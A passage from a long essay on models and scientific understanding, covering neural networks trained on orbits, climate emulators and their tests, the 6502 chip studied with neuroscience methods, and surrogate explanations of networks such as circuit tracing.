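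The team then trained the network on forces directly. They took its predicted forces in five samples of solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fit each sample. The program found five different formulas, all nonsensical. One, cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), depended only on *m*₁, one of the two masses, and not on distance. As a check, they ran the same search on the predictions of a simple method given the true state, and recovered Newton's law all five times.

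The check shows that the search works when the predictions are good. All five formulas came from one trained network, and each was fitted to a different random sample of 1,000 points. The search always returns a formula, and if the predictions are poor, different samples will lead to different formulas. It is therefore safer to conclude that the network predicted forces badly and in no simple pattern than that it contains five laws of gravity.

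Two features of the data made Newton's law hard to find. Vafa and colleagues generated the orbits from Kepler's equation and left out the planets' pulls on one another, so every orbit was a perfect ellipse and knowing the force would not have improved the predictions. Also, the force on a light planet depends on its mass, but its path does not. The team allowed for this by including two correct force values from each test orbit in the training data, leaving only the distance to vary. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the search again produced a nonsensical law.

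The same paper describes a similar result for the board game Othello. Networks trained on records of games almost always chose legal moves. When the team trained one further to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board with the same legal moves. What a network learns seems to depend on what its task rewards, and predicting ellipses does not reward learning about forces.

### Two positions or a hundred

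Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the failure came from how the network received its data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin an unrelated code, so the network had to learn that neighbouring bins are close together, which it did only roughly. Liu and colleagues fed in the coordinates as plain numbers, and added noise to the positions during training so that small errors would not build up when the network predicted many steps ahead. They also varied how many earlier positions the network could use.

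This last change matters because of how Newton's law works over short times. If Δ*t* is the time between observations, then approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + (Δ*t*)² × acceleration

The first two terms give the position the planet would reach if it kept moving in a straight line at its present speed. A network that receives only the last two positions must compute the final term, the force per unit of mass. A network that receives 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse through them and follow it.

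The team looked for each quantity with a linear probe, which checks whether some weighted sum of the network's internal values reproduces it:

| Positions available to the network | R² for the force | R² for the shape and direction of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |

The network with 100 positions, which resembled Kepler, also predicted better over long spans. Liu and colleagues explain that fitting many points is less sensitive to noise, whereas errors in a step-by-step calculation accumulate. But the network that resembled Newton contained the quantity we would want for an explanation.

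However, a probe can show that information is present in a network without showing that the network uses it. A network's internal values may match many quantities at once, and Vafa and colleagues avoided ordinary probes for this reason. Even the network with 100 positions matched the force with an R² of about 0.9. A direct test would alter the internal values that encode the force and check whether the predicted path bends as Newton's law requires, but Liu and colleagues did not report one. They acknowledge that a probe can find only what a researcher already knows to look for, and that their network does not output an equation.

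Their task was also easier. Every planet in their data circled a Sun of the same mass, so the force depended on position alone, while the stars in Vafa's data varied tenfold in mass. They didn't run Vafa's inductive bias probe on their two-position network, so nobody knows whether it would apply the force to a new problem. They speculate that a network with a Newtonian model would work in situations unlike its training data. Testing that would take something like a second star or a sudden change in the Sun's mass, which Newton's laws can handle but Kepler's can't.

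Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, would probably credit both of Liu's networks with some understanding. On his account, a system understands a property of its target if it has an internal model that tracks real regularities and supports reliable predictions, and if those predictions don't come from luck or memorization. He thinks trained networks often meet this standard, but that their understanding is "fractured", because they rely on many locally reliable pieces instead of a few general principles. This suits the orbit networks, as long as we keep it apart from explanatory understanding. An ellipse is a real regularity, and a network that encodes it has more than a list of positions, but it still lacks an answer to what would happen if the Sun changed. (Learned weather models raise the same question with much more at stake.)

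### Right by luck

Freeborn rules out luck by definition, and Ross's reply gives a possible reason why he has to. If the understanding we get from a false model consists of the truths we draw from it, it might not matter how we reached them. Spagnesi, in *Truth, Understanding, and Normativity in Scientific Models*, tests this with a thought experiment. A community explains human behaviour with an astrological model, and by luck its explanations cite the real causes and connect them to their effects correctly. Spagnesi denies that these people understand human behaviour, because the model has no proper connection with it. He compares them to someone who comes home to a burnt-out house and asks a man in a fireman's uniform what happened. The man is a party guest in costume, who correctly guesses that the wiring was faulty. The owner now has a true explanation but seems to understand no more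 than before.

This is a difficulty for the view that true results are enough. Spagnesi answers that scientists must use a model as a standard, comparing it systematically with the phenomena and learning from the deviations. Newton's theory fits this description well. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Urbain Le Verrier worked out where an unseen planet must be, and astronomers found Neptune there in 1846. He later tried the same approach on Mercury, but the planet he proposed does not exist, and Mercury's deviation turned out to be evidence against Newton's theory.

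Many historians hold that the early Copernicans were right for the wrong reasons, since around 1600 an Earth-centred system could account for every major observation just as well. Crupi (2023) disagrees in *The case of early Copernicanism*, arguing that a theory gains strong support when it lets us derive one observed fact from another, independent one, and much less when its supporters adjust it to fit both. Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds strongly support general relativity for this reason. They follow from the theory and other facts about the solar system, with nothing left to adjust.

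Crupi's test also helps with the astrologers. Spagnesi thinks we can't justify a model by its results, because we can always imagine that those results were lucky too. But luck becomes a less plausible explanation as correct results accumulate, particularly if the model stays accurate after someone changes the circumstances. If an astrological model did so for years, researchers would start to ask what it was tracking. Ptolemy's system had a similar clue that it was tracking something. The line from the centre of each outer planet's epicycle to the planet was always parallel to the line from the Earth to the Sun. Within the system this was a coincidence, but Copernicus explained it by the Earth's motion.

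## Climate: simulations, simple models and learned emulators

For centuries, astronomers could predict the motions of the planets with a model that had the causes wrong, because those motions repeat. Climate scientists can rely much less on repetition, because they want to know about a warmer world that nobody has observed. Some of their models fit on half a page, while others take months to run on a supercomputer. In the last few years they have also trained neural networks to imitate the large simulations or the weather record.

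### A calculation on half a page

Sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere with a strength of about 1,361 watts per square metre. The Earth intercepts it as a disc, but its surface is four times as large as that disc, so the average over the surface is 340. About 30% bounces back into space, and the Earth absorbs the other 238. A body at temperature *T* radiates σ*T*⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ if *T* is in kelvin. If the Earth is neither warming nor cooling, it must radiate as much as it absorbs:

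σ*T*⁴ = 238, so *T* = 255 K

That is −18 °C. The measured average near the ground is about 288 K, or 15 °C.

A simple greenhouse model adds a layer of air that lets sunlight through but absorbs all the heat radiating from the ground. Only this layer radiates to space, so it must send 238 watts per square metre upwards, and it sends the same amount back down. The ground receives 238 from the Sun and 238 from the layer. To stay in balance it must radiate 476, which requires a temperature of 303 K.

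This small model explains why the ground is warmer than sunlight alone would make it. It also answers some what-if questions. If the Sun became 1% brighter, for example, the ground would warm by about 0.7 K, because temperature grows with the fourth root of the energy absorbed.

The model's 15-degree error is harder to interpret. Suppose the layer absorbs only a fraction *a* of the heat from the ground. Half of what it absorbs goes up and half comes back down, so

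σ*T*⁴(1 − *a*/2) = 238

With *a* = 0.78 the temperature is exactly 288 K, but only because we chose *a* to give that result. The real atmosphere absorbs about 90% of the heat from the ground, and *a* = 0.9 gives 296 K. That is too warm partly because the model omits the heat that rising air and evaporation carry away from the ground, so the match at 0.78 comes from errors that cancel.

We also can't use the model alone to find the effect of carbon dioxide, because nothing in it connects *a* to the gas. Physicists calculate from laboratory measurements that doubling carbon dioxide would cut the heat escaping to space by about 4 watts per square metre. At 255 K, each degree of warming increases that heat by 3.8 watts per square metre, so about 1 K of warming would restore the balance if nothing else changed. The warming will probably be between 2.5 and 4 K, mainly because warmer air holds more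 water vapour (itself a greenhouse gas), bright ice melts and clouds change. Estimating those effects takes a much larger model.

### Simulation and understanding

A general circulation model divides the atmosphere and ocean into boxes, often about 100 kilometres wide, and calculates how air, water and heat move between them in short time steps. A thundercloud is much smaller than a box, so modellers use parameterizations, simple formulas that estimate the combined effect of clouds and other small processes from the average conditions in each box. For example, in a formula for rain, air near the ground may rise and drop some of its water once it becomes warm and moist enough.

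Isaac Held's 2005 paper *The Gap between Simulation and Understanding in Climate Modeling* shows rainfall maps from three versions of one simplified model. The versions differed only in their formula for rising moist air, but they produced clearly different tropical rain belts.

Held complained that scientists could simulate the climate increasingly well but couldn't explain what their simulations did. He considered the reply that this doesn't matter, because modellers can test each component separately and then connect them. He agreed that this works for radiation through clear air, where they can check a climate model's fast code against slow calculations for each wavelength. But modellers had no agreed formula for rising moist air, so they improved their models by tinkering. Someone who understands how the whole model behaves can tinker less randomly and work out why two models disagree.

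Held's remedy was a model hierarchy, in which scientists add or remove one source of complexity at a time. Biologists find such a hierarchy in nature, since much of what they learn from bacteria also applies to flies, mice and people. Climate scientists have to build their own and persuade colleagues to study the same few models. Held suggested a two-layer model of the atmosphere without water vapour, dating from 1956, as the field's equivalent of *E. coli*. He expected the big simulations of his day to be obsolete within a lifetime, but thought a simple, elegant model could remain useful for generations.

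The best evidence for the ladder comes from the work of Syukuro Manabe, who shared the 2021 Nobel Prize in Physics. Bordoni, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The futures of climate modeling*, describe how he added complexity one step at a time:

| What the model included | What it predicted as carbon dioxide rose |
|---|---|
| A column of air, with radiation and vertical mixing (1967) | The lower atmosphere warms and the stratosphere cools |
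| Winds, and ice that reflects sunlight (1975 and 1980) | The Arctic warms most, and the tropics warm strongly high up |
| Land and a moving ocean (1989) | Land warms faster than sea, and the Southern Ocean lags behind |

Scientists have since observed all of these changes. Because Manabe added the ingredients one at a time, he could also tell which of them produced each result. The stratosphere, for instance, would cool even without winds or oceans, because extra carbon dioxide helps its thin air radiate heat to space.

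Bordoni and colleagues want climate scientists to keep using many kinds of model, including machine learning and simulations with grid boxes a kilometre wide. Reed, Medeiros and colleagues (*Why idealized models are more important than ever in Earth system science*, 2025) worry that simplified models are becoming harder to maintain inside the large modelling systems. Susan Trumbore (2025), an editor of the journal that published their commentary, adds that kilometre-scale simulations and machine learning have made climate modelling even more complex.

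A ladder does not guarantee good predictions. Bordoni and colleagues note that surface temperatures in the tropical Pacific have not followed the trend that models simulate. But scientists can use the ladder to look for the step at which such an error enters. They used reduced and detailed models of the frog-egg clock together in much the same way.

### Learning from the weather record

Developers of a climate emulator start with a long series of global weather maps, taken from a climate simulation or from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. They train a neural network to predict each map from the one before it, often six hours earlier, by adjusting millions of internal numbers, called weights, until the average error is small. To forecast further ahead, they feed each prediction back in as the next input. The trained emulator runs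 hundreds of times faster than a physics-based climate model.

Machine learning can also play a smaller part. Quanta Magazine (2026) contrasts two researchers' approaches to clouds. Tapio Schneider uses machine learning to represent clouds inside a physics-based model. Chris Bretherton suspects that equations will never capture clouds fully, so he builds emulators that learn from data and barely use equations. He argues that a perfect model in a hundred years would come too late to help.

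Emulators reproduce much of the recent past, but that is weak evidence because they were trained on it. *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (2026) tested eight emulators that received only observed sea surface temperature and sea ice extent. The best emulators reproduced the warming over land about as well as physics-based models did, while others showed barely any. Most also reproduced the cooling of the stratosphere, although nothing in their inputs could have caused it.

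A likely explanation is that a network can predict stratospheric cooling from sea warming because rising carbon dioxide causes both, just as a forecaster can predict a storm from a falling barometer. The prediction would fail if something else warmed the sea, such as a brighter Sun, which would also warm the stratosphere.

Some emulators take carbon dioxide as an input but may not use it correctly. In *Language-model agents map and edit the weights of climate emulators*, Pantiukhin, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026) held carbon dioxide constant in one such emulator and measured the height of a pressure level, which rises as the air below it warms. About 86% of the trend in that height from 1995 to 2014 disappeared. That share is suspiciously large, because the emulator also receives sea temperatures, and a warmer sea should produce most of the trend by itself.

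### Disturbing an emulator

A more direct test is to change something and see whether the emulator responds as the atmosphere would. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, did this with Pangu-Weather, an emulator from the Chinese company Huawei. They started from average conditions, in which nothing much happens, and added one disturbance at a time:

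- Steady heating in the tropics produced the nearby winds that theory predicts, and waves that spread towards the poles.
- A small disturbance in the winter jet stream over the North Pacific grew into a storm with realistic fronts.
- When they changed the pressure pattern but left the air at rest, winds developed to balance it within about six hours.
- An area of low pressure over the subtropical Atlantic grew into a hurricane if it was deeper than about 5 hectopascals, but not if they removed all the moisture from the air.

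These situations do not resemble the training data, so the emulator had probably learned something general about how air moves. Removing the moisture is close to an intervention in Woodward's sense, and the result was right. But Hakim and Masanam compared the results with theory, not with a physics-based model running the same experiments.

In the real atmosphere, tiny disturbances grow until they change the weather everywhere, so nobody can forecast individual days far ahead. *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather strongly damps small random disturbances in its first step, and that earlier researchers found no such "butterfly effect" in it. It can therefore forecast a growing storm well but give a poor estimate of how long the weather remains predictable.

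### An ocean of 6,000 years ago

Six thousand years ago, in the mid-Holocene, the Earth's axis tilted slightly more than it does now and its orbit had a slightly different shape, so the seasons differed from today's, although temperatures stayed mostly within the modern range. Subel and Zanna (2026), in *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response*, used this period to test an ocean emulator. They trained it on 3,500 months of a climate model's pre-industrial simulation, then gave it the sunlight, winds and surface heating from the same model's mid-Holocene simulation.

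Since the surface heating already contains part of the answer, the study compared the emulator with two simpler methods that use only surface conditions. One is a linear formula for each place, and the other is a network like the emulator that is not given the ocean's state.

| | Emulator | Linear formula | Surface-only network | Physics-based model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the seasons, upper 500 m of the Pacific (correlation with the physics-based model) | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 1 |
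| Size of the long-term temperature change, Southern Ocean | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Average depth of that change | 339 m | 259 m | 215 m | 442 m |

The simpler methods could not reproduce the change in the seasons, so the emulator must have been using the state of the ocean. But the emulator underestimated most changes. Between 200 and 1,000 metres down, where the ocean responds slowly, its map of the long-term temperature change had a correlation of 0.01 with the correct one.

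Subel and Zanna also tested the emulator at different stages of training. Its average error in the familiar climate did not predict how well it would respond to the new one, so developers who choose the version with the smallest error may choose one that responds badly to change. The reference ocean of 6,000 years ago was itself a simulation, so even a perfect score would have shown only that the emulator matched another model.

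### Unfamiliar seasons and extreme heat

*No Epoch Like the Present* (Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) tested emulators that would replace a physics-based model's parameterizations of small-scale processes such as clouds and radiation. The study trained 336 networks, each on one season in one region, and tested them on the other three seasons. Some seasons are harder to predict than others, so it divided each network's error by that of a network trained on the test season. This relative error grew as the test season became less like the training season, whatever the type of network.

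To test whether seasons are a fair stand-in for climate change, they trained other networks to predict monthly rainfall. In three of four regions, networks that performed better on an unfamiliar season also performed better on 2019–2025 after training on 1979–1988.

Stanley-Clamp and colleagues then compared networks that predict radiation at the ground with a short physical formula that has 38 adjustable numbers. The formula was less accurate than the networks in the season used for training, but its accuracy fell much less in unfamiliar seasons. Using separate small networks for clear and cloudy skies combined some strengths of both approaches. They conclude that no current emulator has learned the underlying physics well enough to generalize. Their tests support this for emulators of small-scale processes, but not for emulators of the whole atmosphere.

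Emulators of the whole atmosphere have trouble with extremes. Decancq, Mortier and colleagues (2026), in *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability*, compared six emulators with three physics-based systems on forecasts 10 to 15 days ahead. The comparison covered ordinary days and six recent heatwaves, including the "heat dome" over the Pacific Northwest in June 2021. The emulator FuXi had the smallest error on ordinary days, 8% below that of a forecast of the average for the time of year, but its error rose by 30% in the heatwaves. The European weather centre's physics-based system caught more of the extreme heat than any emulator did.

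The way developers train emulators explains much of this. Suppose a city has a 20% chance of being 10 degrees hotter than normal in two weeks, and will otherwise be at its normal temperature. The forecast with the smallest average squared error is 2 degrees above normal, a temperature the city will not have. A network trained to minimize squared error learns to forecast such averages, which blurs its maps. A physics-based forecast shows a realistic heatwave but may put it in the wrong place. Blurring is therefore partly a sensible response to uncertainty, but the European centre's emulator, AIFS, blurred less and had the smallest error in the heatwaves.

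Some errors involve missing physical processes. Dry soil helps keep land hot for days because little water is left to evaporate and cool it. *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory* (2026) measured how long a summer temperature anomaly over land helps predict later temperatures. The link almost vanished after 12 days in a physics-based model and 11 days in ERA5, but within 8 days in the emulators trained on them. The emulators still reproduced how often extreme heat occurred, so a researcher who checked only the number of hot days would miss the error.

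### Looking for causes inside the network

When a physics-based model makes an error, its developers can look for the formula responsible, but an emulator's weights have no physical labels. In November 2026, Pantiukhin and colleagues reported an attempt to find out what the weights do. Under human supervision, language-model agents changed groups of weights in many emulators, recorded how the next forecast changed, and checked one another's work.

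The resulting maps were reliable for a single step. In ACE2, an emulator of the atmosphere, the pattern of changes identified which of 28 groups the agents had altered, even on dates they had not used to draw the maps. But climate develops over years. Before running ACE2 for a year with altered weights, the team wrote down 41 predictions based on the maps, and 12 came true. Within a month, most of the patterns no longer identified the altered group.

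The team also edited the emulators' weights to correct known faults, with mixed results. Pangu-Weather develops a cold bias over 60 days, and one edit reduced it from 2.09 to 0.78 K. But in ten-day tests, adding a fixed amount of warming after every step worked at least as well, so the edit probably did not remove the cause of the bias. An edit to another emulator, DLESyM, cut its global temperature error by more than a third, but every edited run failed at least 9 of 80 climate checks.

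The most informative edit was to NeuralGCM, which solves the equations of fluid motion and uses a network only for small-scale processes. One version broke down after about four months of simulated weather. The agents traced this to six columns of weights that adjust the winds on the three highest levels. Halving those weights and correcting the air pressure kept the model running for 5 to 11 simulated years. Random changes of the same size to the same weights did not prevent the breakdown. The agents could find the cause more easily because the network's outputs are labelled as physical quantities.

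Physical theory helped in another way with FourCastNet 3, an emulator of the whole atmosphere. The thickness of a layer of air depends on its temperature and humidity, since warm air takes up more room. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training-free hydrostatic adjustment and limiters allow stable multi-year rollouts*, checked whether the emulator's predictions obey this relation, called hydrostatic balance. In 20 long runs, the imbalance crossed a warning threshold a median of 66 days before the run failed. They then restored the balance whenever a run crossed the threshold, and kept some winds and surface temperatures within set ranges. All 40 corrected runs lasted two years, while all 40 uncorrected runs failed. The set ranges make the corrected emulator less useful for predicting an unfamiliar climate, but the early warning came from a physical law that the network had not fully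 learned.

### Adequate for which purpose?

The philosopher Wendy Parker argues that evidence can support only the claim that a climate model is adequate for a particular purpose, such as estimating the global average temperature in 2050 to within half a degree. It cannot confirm the model as a whole, because scientists already know that parts of it are false. In later work she adds that adequacy also depends on who uses the model, how, and in what circumstances.

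On this view, many emulators are adequate for forecasting next week's weather. Forecasters can check the predictions against the weather each day, and they need no theory to see that the emulator works. Nobody can check a forecast for 2080 this way, so to argue that a model is adequate for that purpose, scientists need a reason to think that what worked in the past will still work when conditions change. Manabe's steps provide such a reason because each prediction depends on known physics, but an emulator's good match with the last forty years does not, as the stratosphere example showed.

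Understanding is also a purpose, and whether a model serves it depends on what someone wants to understand. O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence*, distinguish knowing that a model passes a test, knowing which inputs its outputs depend on, and knowing which of its parts causes a success or failure. They think climate scientists have often gained the third kind of knowledge from physics-based models, though only to a degree, because the parts interact. Methods for explaining neural networks mostly identify which inputs matter, but O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues hope researchers will build emulators that allow the third kind too. The repair of NeuralGCM is a small example of it. The repair explains why a network amplified the wind, but would not by itself explain anything about the real atmosphere.

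An emulator could still help someone understand the atmosphere. Hakim and Masanam suggest using emulators to test many ideas quickly before running expensive simulations. For example, they propose studying the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a band of rain that moves eastward through the tropics every month or two and that existing theory and models do not explain well. If an emulator produced it realistically, researchers could remove moisture or change the winds and see when the oscillation disappears.

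The answers would at first be about the emulator. Scientists already knew that moisture drives hurricanes, so if the emulator had produced one in dry air, they would have blamed the emulator. Without such knowledge about the rain band, they could not tell a discovery from a fault in the network and would have to check the result against observations or a physics-based model. Even a list of changes that stop the rain band would not explain why they do. This resembles the gap between Vafa and colleagues' orbit network and Newton's law, although Hakim and Masanam's emulator passed more tests of its responses.

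Physics-based simulations arguably have the same problem, since scientists also have to check them against observations and, as Held argued, running one does not explain the climate. The difference between simulations and emulators is smaller than it first appears, and it could shrink further if researchers train emulators on many different climates or give them physically meaningful parts. For now, though, a physicist who doubts a simulation can examine its equations, remove one and compare the result with a simpler model. Someone who has only an emulator can run it again with different inputs, but would need physical theory to decide which of its answers to believe.

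## A computer chip and neural networks: when the exact model is already in hand

Engineers have an exact model of a computer chip, because they can list every transistor and wire on it, and the developers of a neural network have a file of all its weights. Anyone with such a record can change one part, run the system again and see the result, which nobody can do with an exact model of the atmosphere, a living cell or a forest, because none exists. Yet engineers explain a chip in terms of adders and memory rather than transistors, and researchers keep looking for simpler descriptions of networks whose weights they already have.

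### Studying a chip as if it were a brain

The MOS 6502 processor ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and a nearly identical chip ran Atari's games console. A team called Visual6502 dissolved the chip's casing in hot acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. Their simulation tracks the voltage on every wire and is accurate enough to run the original games.

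Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, treated the simulated 6502 chip like an animal's brain. They used standard methods from brain research to study its "behaviours", which were starting up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Engineers know how the chip works, so the methods' results can be checked against the right answer, which neuroscientists can't do for a brain.

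The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers. It adds them with a row of one-bit adders, each handling one column of binary digits. A one-bit adder takes two digits and the carry from the column before. It outputs 1 if an odd number of the three are 1, and passes on a carry if at least two are. Each adder consists of a few logic gates, and each gate of a few transistors. Anyone who understands this knows what the adder's transistors do in any program.

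The methods found plenty of structure, but not this:

| Method | What it found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sort transistors by their connections | Several "types", such as those that store a value | There is one physical type, and the groups mix local and wider circuitry |
| Disable transistors one at a time | 186 transistors that only one game needs | No transistor is specific to a game |
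| Compare a transistor's activity with the brightness of the last pixel | Strong responses to particular brightness levels in a few transistors | The transistors shown have no direct role in setting brightness |
| Compare transistors with one another | Very weak links between most pairs, but strong patterns across 64 at once | Simple interactions produce these patterns |
| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms that differ between regions, much like brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
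| Check whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | The registers (small stores of numbers) affect the accumulator, which holds results | True, but in Pitfall the method missed the accumulator's effect on the registers |
| Compress all the activity into six signals | Signals that match the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | Both are real, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information |

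The experiment with disabled transistors is the closest to an ordinary test of causes. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor permanently on and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. About 200 more stopped two games and 186 stopped only one. A careless researcher might conclude that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong, a finding Jonas and Kording call "grossly misleading". Disabling one of these transistors probably stops only Donkey Kong because that game's opening instructions use a circuit that the other two games' openings don't.

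Each of these 186 results correctly answers a what-if question about one transistor and one game, which by Woodward's standard should have some explanatory value. But the results don't carry over to a fourth game, whereas knowledge of the adder does. More data would not have helped, since the simulation already produced 1.5 gigabytes a second and left nothing out.

### Replies to the chip study

The idea had already appeared in a 2014 thought experiment, *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*. In it, a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. She picks out those with a faulty display, finds that their damage overlaps at the video card, and concludes that the video card is necessary for the display. She is right, but she still can't explain how a computer works.

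Critics doubted that the chip resembles a brain closely enough for the comparison to be fair. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski calls it "provocative, but misleading". Brains have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, their connections change as they learn, and evolution shaped them for particular tasks. Jonas and Kording answer that the chip is in several ways easier to study than a brain, since it has one kind of part, behaves the same way every time and gives an experimenter access to every part. They grant that brain areas may be more specialized than parts of a chip, so a method that fails on the 6502 could still work on a brain. The study does show that researchers can get results that look like good brain data from a system they have not understood.

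Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, blame the practice of disabling one part at a time. They evolved a small network that plays Space Invaders. It scored 337 on average, against 148 for random play and 1,652 for people. Removing neuron 0 alone barely affected the score, but cutting the link from neuron 0 back to itself did more damage than cutting any other single connection. Removing the neuron also removes that link, so the two results seem to conflict. A likely explanation is that the link restrains the neuron, so cutting only the link lets the neuron disrupt the others, whereas removing the neuron also removes the source of the disruption.

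They then removed neurons in many combinations and averaged how much each neuron added to the score, a measure that economists call the Shapley value. Neuron 0 now ranked as the most important. This is an improvement, but a Shapley value gives only a neuron's share of the score. To find out what the important neurons did, Fakhar and Hilgetag had to study the network's activity, where they found neurons inhibiting themselves and each other. The method also requires much more computation as systems grow. The 6502 has about 6.2 million pairs of transistors, and testing larger groups would add more combinations.

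Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, suggests building up from small pieces. An experimenter could set the voltages on one transistor and record the result, then repeat this with a handful of transistors to discover the logic gates, and then with an adder. Combined with the wiring diagram, these experiments might lead to the engineers' own description of the chip. The method depends on knowing where one module ends and the next begins, and Benster points out that nobody knows what the brain's modules are. Jonas and Kording similarly admit that they could have looked for adders in the chip if they had known it contained them.

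### Fitting a simpler model to a network

*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) proposes trying out brain-research methods on artificial networks too, but points out that nobody knows the right answer for a network, as they do for the chip. Engineers designed the 6502 from adders and registers, but training sets a network's weights automatically, so no designer can say what each part is for.

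Many researchers therefore study a surrogate that they can follow, and judge it by its fidelity, meaning how closely its outputs match the network's. To build a global surrogate, which imitates the whole network, they run the network on many inputs and train a short decision tree, a list of rules or a linear formula to reproduce its outputs. A local surrogate imitates the network only for inputs close to a given one. To explain why a network rejected a loan application, for example, a program makes many slightly altered copies of the application, runs the network on each, and fits a linear formula to the results. The size of each coefficient suggests how much that item mattered.

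A third approach replaces some of the network's internal parts. Each layer of a language model contains attention components, which move information between words, and blocks of neurons, which transform that information. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to read. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, replaces the blocks of neurons with a large set of trained "features". Only about a hundred features are active for each word, and researchers can often give them a meaning.

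The largest replacement model for a small 18-layer language model had 10 million features and chose the same next word (or piece of a word) as the original in 50% of tests. The tests used only cases where the original was right but less than 80% confident, to leave out easy ones, so the match on ordinary text is probably better. Even so, small errors build up from layer to layer, and a model that differs from the original in half of these tests is a poor basis for explaining any particular answer.

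Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected version for each piece of text they study. They hold the attention patterns fixed and add back whatever the features got wrong, so that the output matches the original exactly. In one example, the text names an invented organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, followed by an opening bracket and the letter N, and the model completes the acronym with "DAG". The diagram of the corrected model shows features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each activates another feature that promotes the word's first letter in the right position, and those features activate one that promotes "DAG".

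The full diagram can contain millions of links. Removing the less important parts cuts the number of features and other nodes by a factor of ten, but the diagram then accounts for a fifth less of the model's behaviour. A person groups the remaining nodes by hand. The diagram also doesn't show why the model attended to certain words. For example, the word "National" has little influence in the diagram, probably because it affects the attention patterns, which the method holds fixed.

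### A surrogate that is right 95% of the time

A high fidelity score can hide important errors in a surrogate. For example, one tiny network outputs *x*, except in the 5% of inputs where a rare trigger is on, when it outputs −*x*. The surrogate "output = *x*" has 95% fidelity but is wrong every time the trigger is on. It also gives the wrong answer to the most interesting what-if question, because it predicts that switching the trigger on changes nothing.

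The 95% fidelity depends as much on the mix of inputs as on the surrogate. If someone learns about the trigger and uses it in half of all inputs, fidelity falls to 50%, although neither the network nor the surrogate has changed. A random sample of 100 inputs would miss a trigger present in 5% of inputs only 0.6% of the time. But if the trigger were present in one input in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 would miss it 90% of the time, and measured fidelity would then be 100%.

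The choice of score matters too. Suppose *x* is spread evenly around zero. The straight line with the smallest average squared error is then 0.9*x*, which has an R² of 0.81, slightly better than the 0.80 for "output = *x*". But 0.9*x* is exactly right only when *x* is zero.

Another problem with a local fit is that it depends on which altered copies of the input the program makes. For the input with *x* = 3 and the trigger off, if the copies change only *x*, the fitted formula has a slope of 1, and *x* seems to be all that matters. If the program also switches the trigger on in half of the copies, the slopes of 1 and −1 cancel, so the formula gives *x* no influence and the trigger an effect of −6. Both fits are correct for the same input, and nothing in the network determines which copies to make.

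The network can also show why an exact match proves little. Suppose a researcher studies the input with *x* = 3 and the trigger on. The network outputs −3 and the surrogate outputs 3, so she adds a fixed correction of −6 to the surrogate to make them match, as Ameisen and colleagues do when they add back their errors.

| Input | Network | Surrogate | Surrogate with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* = 3, trigger on | −3 | 3 | −3 |
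| *x* = 4, trigger on | −4 | 4 | −2 |
| *x* = 3, trigger off | 3 | 3 | −3 |

The corrected surrogate is exact for the input she used to build it and wrong for both changed versions of that input. Ameisen and colleagues warn that their corrected models may match an output without using the same mechanism. They test for this by strengthening or weakening a feature inside the original model and checking whether other features and the output change as the diagram predicts. The changes were mostly in the predicted direction, with some deviations. These results are much better evidence of a shared mechanism than the exact match, which they built in.

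### Should anyone explain an opaque model?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks this approach is a mistake for important decisions. In her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, she argues that a surrogate can't be completely faithful, because if it were, it would equal the original model and nobody would need the original. If an explanation is right 90% of the time, the person relying on it doesn't know which 10% is wrong.

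One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores and concluded that they depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin thinks the scores may depend on age along a curve that the simple model could not represent. If so, the apparent effect of race might come from the simple model. She also reports that three rules about age, sex and past offences, which a court could read in full, predict arrests about as well as COMPAS does.

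Her advice suits decisions about loans or bail, where the inputs are a few meaningful facts, and the tiny network, whose behaviour can be described in one sentence. But nobody has a short list of rules that can translate a novel, so for language models we have to choose between an imperfect explanation and no explanation.

Will Fleisher replied in 2022 to the charge that surrogates work completely differently from the systems they are supposed to explain, and so only rationalize them. He compares surrogates to idealized scientific models, which also misrepresent their targets but still give genuine understanding. On this view, Rudin's objection would count equally against the ideal gas model.

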